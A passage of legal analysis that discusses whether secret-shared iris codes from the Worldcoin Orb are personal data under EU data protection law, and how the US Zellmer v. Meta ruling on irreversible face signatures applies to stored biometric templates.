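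World can argue that a university holding one share of each code is in a better position than Deloitte. Deloitte received readable comments that might have contained clues about their authors, while a single share reveals nothing about the iris. The Bavarian authority's unqualified statement that pseudonymous data are personal data is too broad after this judgment.

Data protection authorities can reply that the judgment requires them to look at the organisation that collects the data. The Orb computes a complete, readable iris code, so whoever is responsible for the Orb must have a legal ground for processing it and must tell people who will receive the shares. The Bavarian decision also rested mainly on what the Foundation itself could do with the shares, rather than what each recipient could do alone. An operator's inability to read its own share would not settle the matter if the operators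 together recognise people on someone's instructions.

The judgment does not settle who is responsible for such a joint system. Tools for Humanity says that the data are anonymous after they leave the Orb, the Foundation has reportedly withdrawn from processing, and each operator could argue that its own share identifies nobody. If all of this were correct, nobody would have to answer an erasure request for a database that can recognise millions of people. The Bavarian authority's focus on the purpose of the processing avoids that result, but the court did not rule on secret sharing or biometric data, so the authority's argument remains untested in that court.

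### An American ruling that relied on irreversibility

In the United States, evidence that nobody could reverse a template helped Meta win *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024). A man who did not use Facebook had sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law because the site computed "face signatures" from photographs of him that friends had uploaded. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the law did not cover the signatures because they could not identify him, and it accepted that nobody could recover information about his face from them.

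Published attacks on face embeddings make that kind of evidence much harder to accept for templates in general. But Facebook compared each signature with its users' templates and then discarded it, leaving no stored record of the man to invert or search. A deduplication system has to keep its records, so its operator can draw little support from the ruling.
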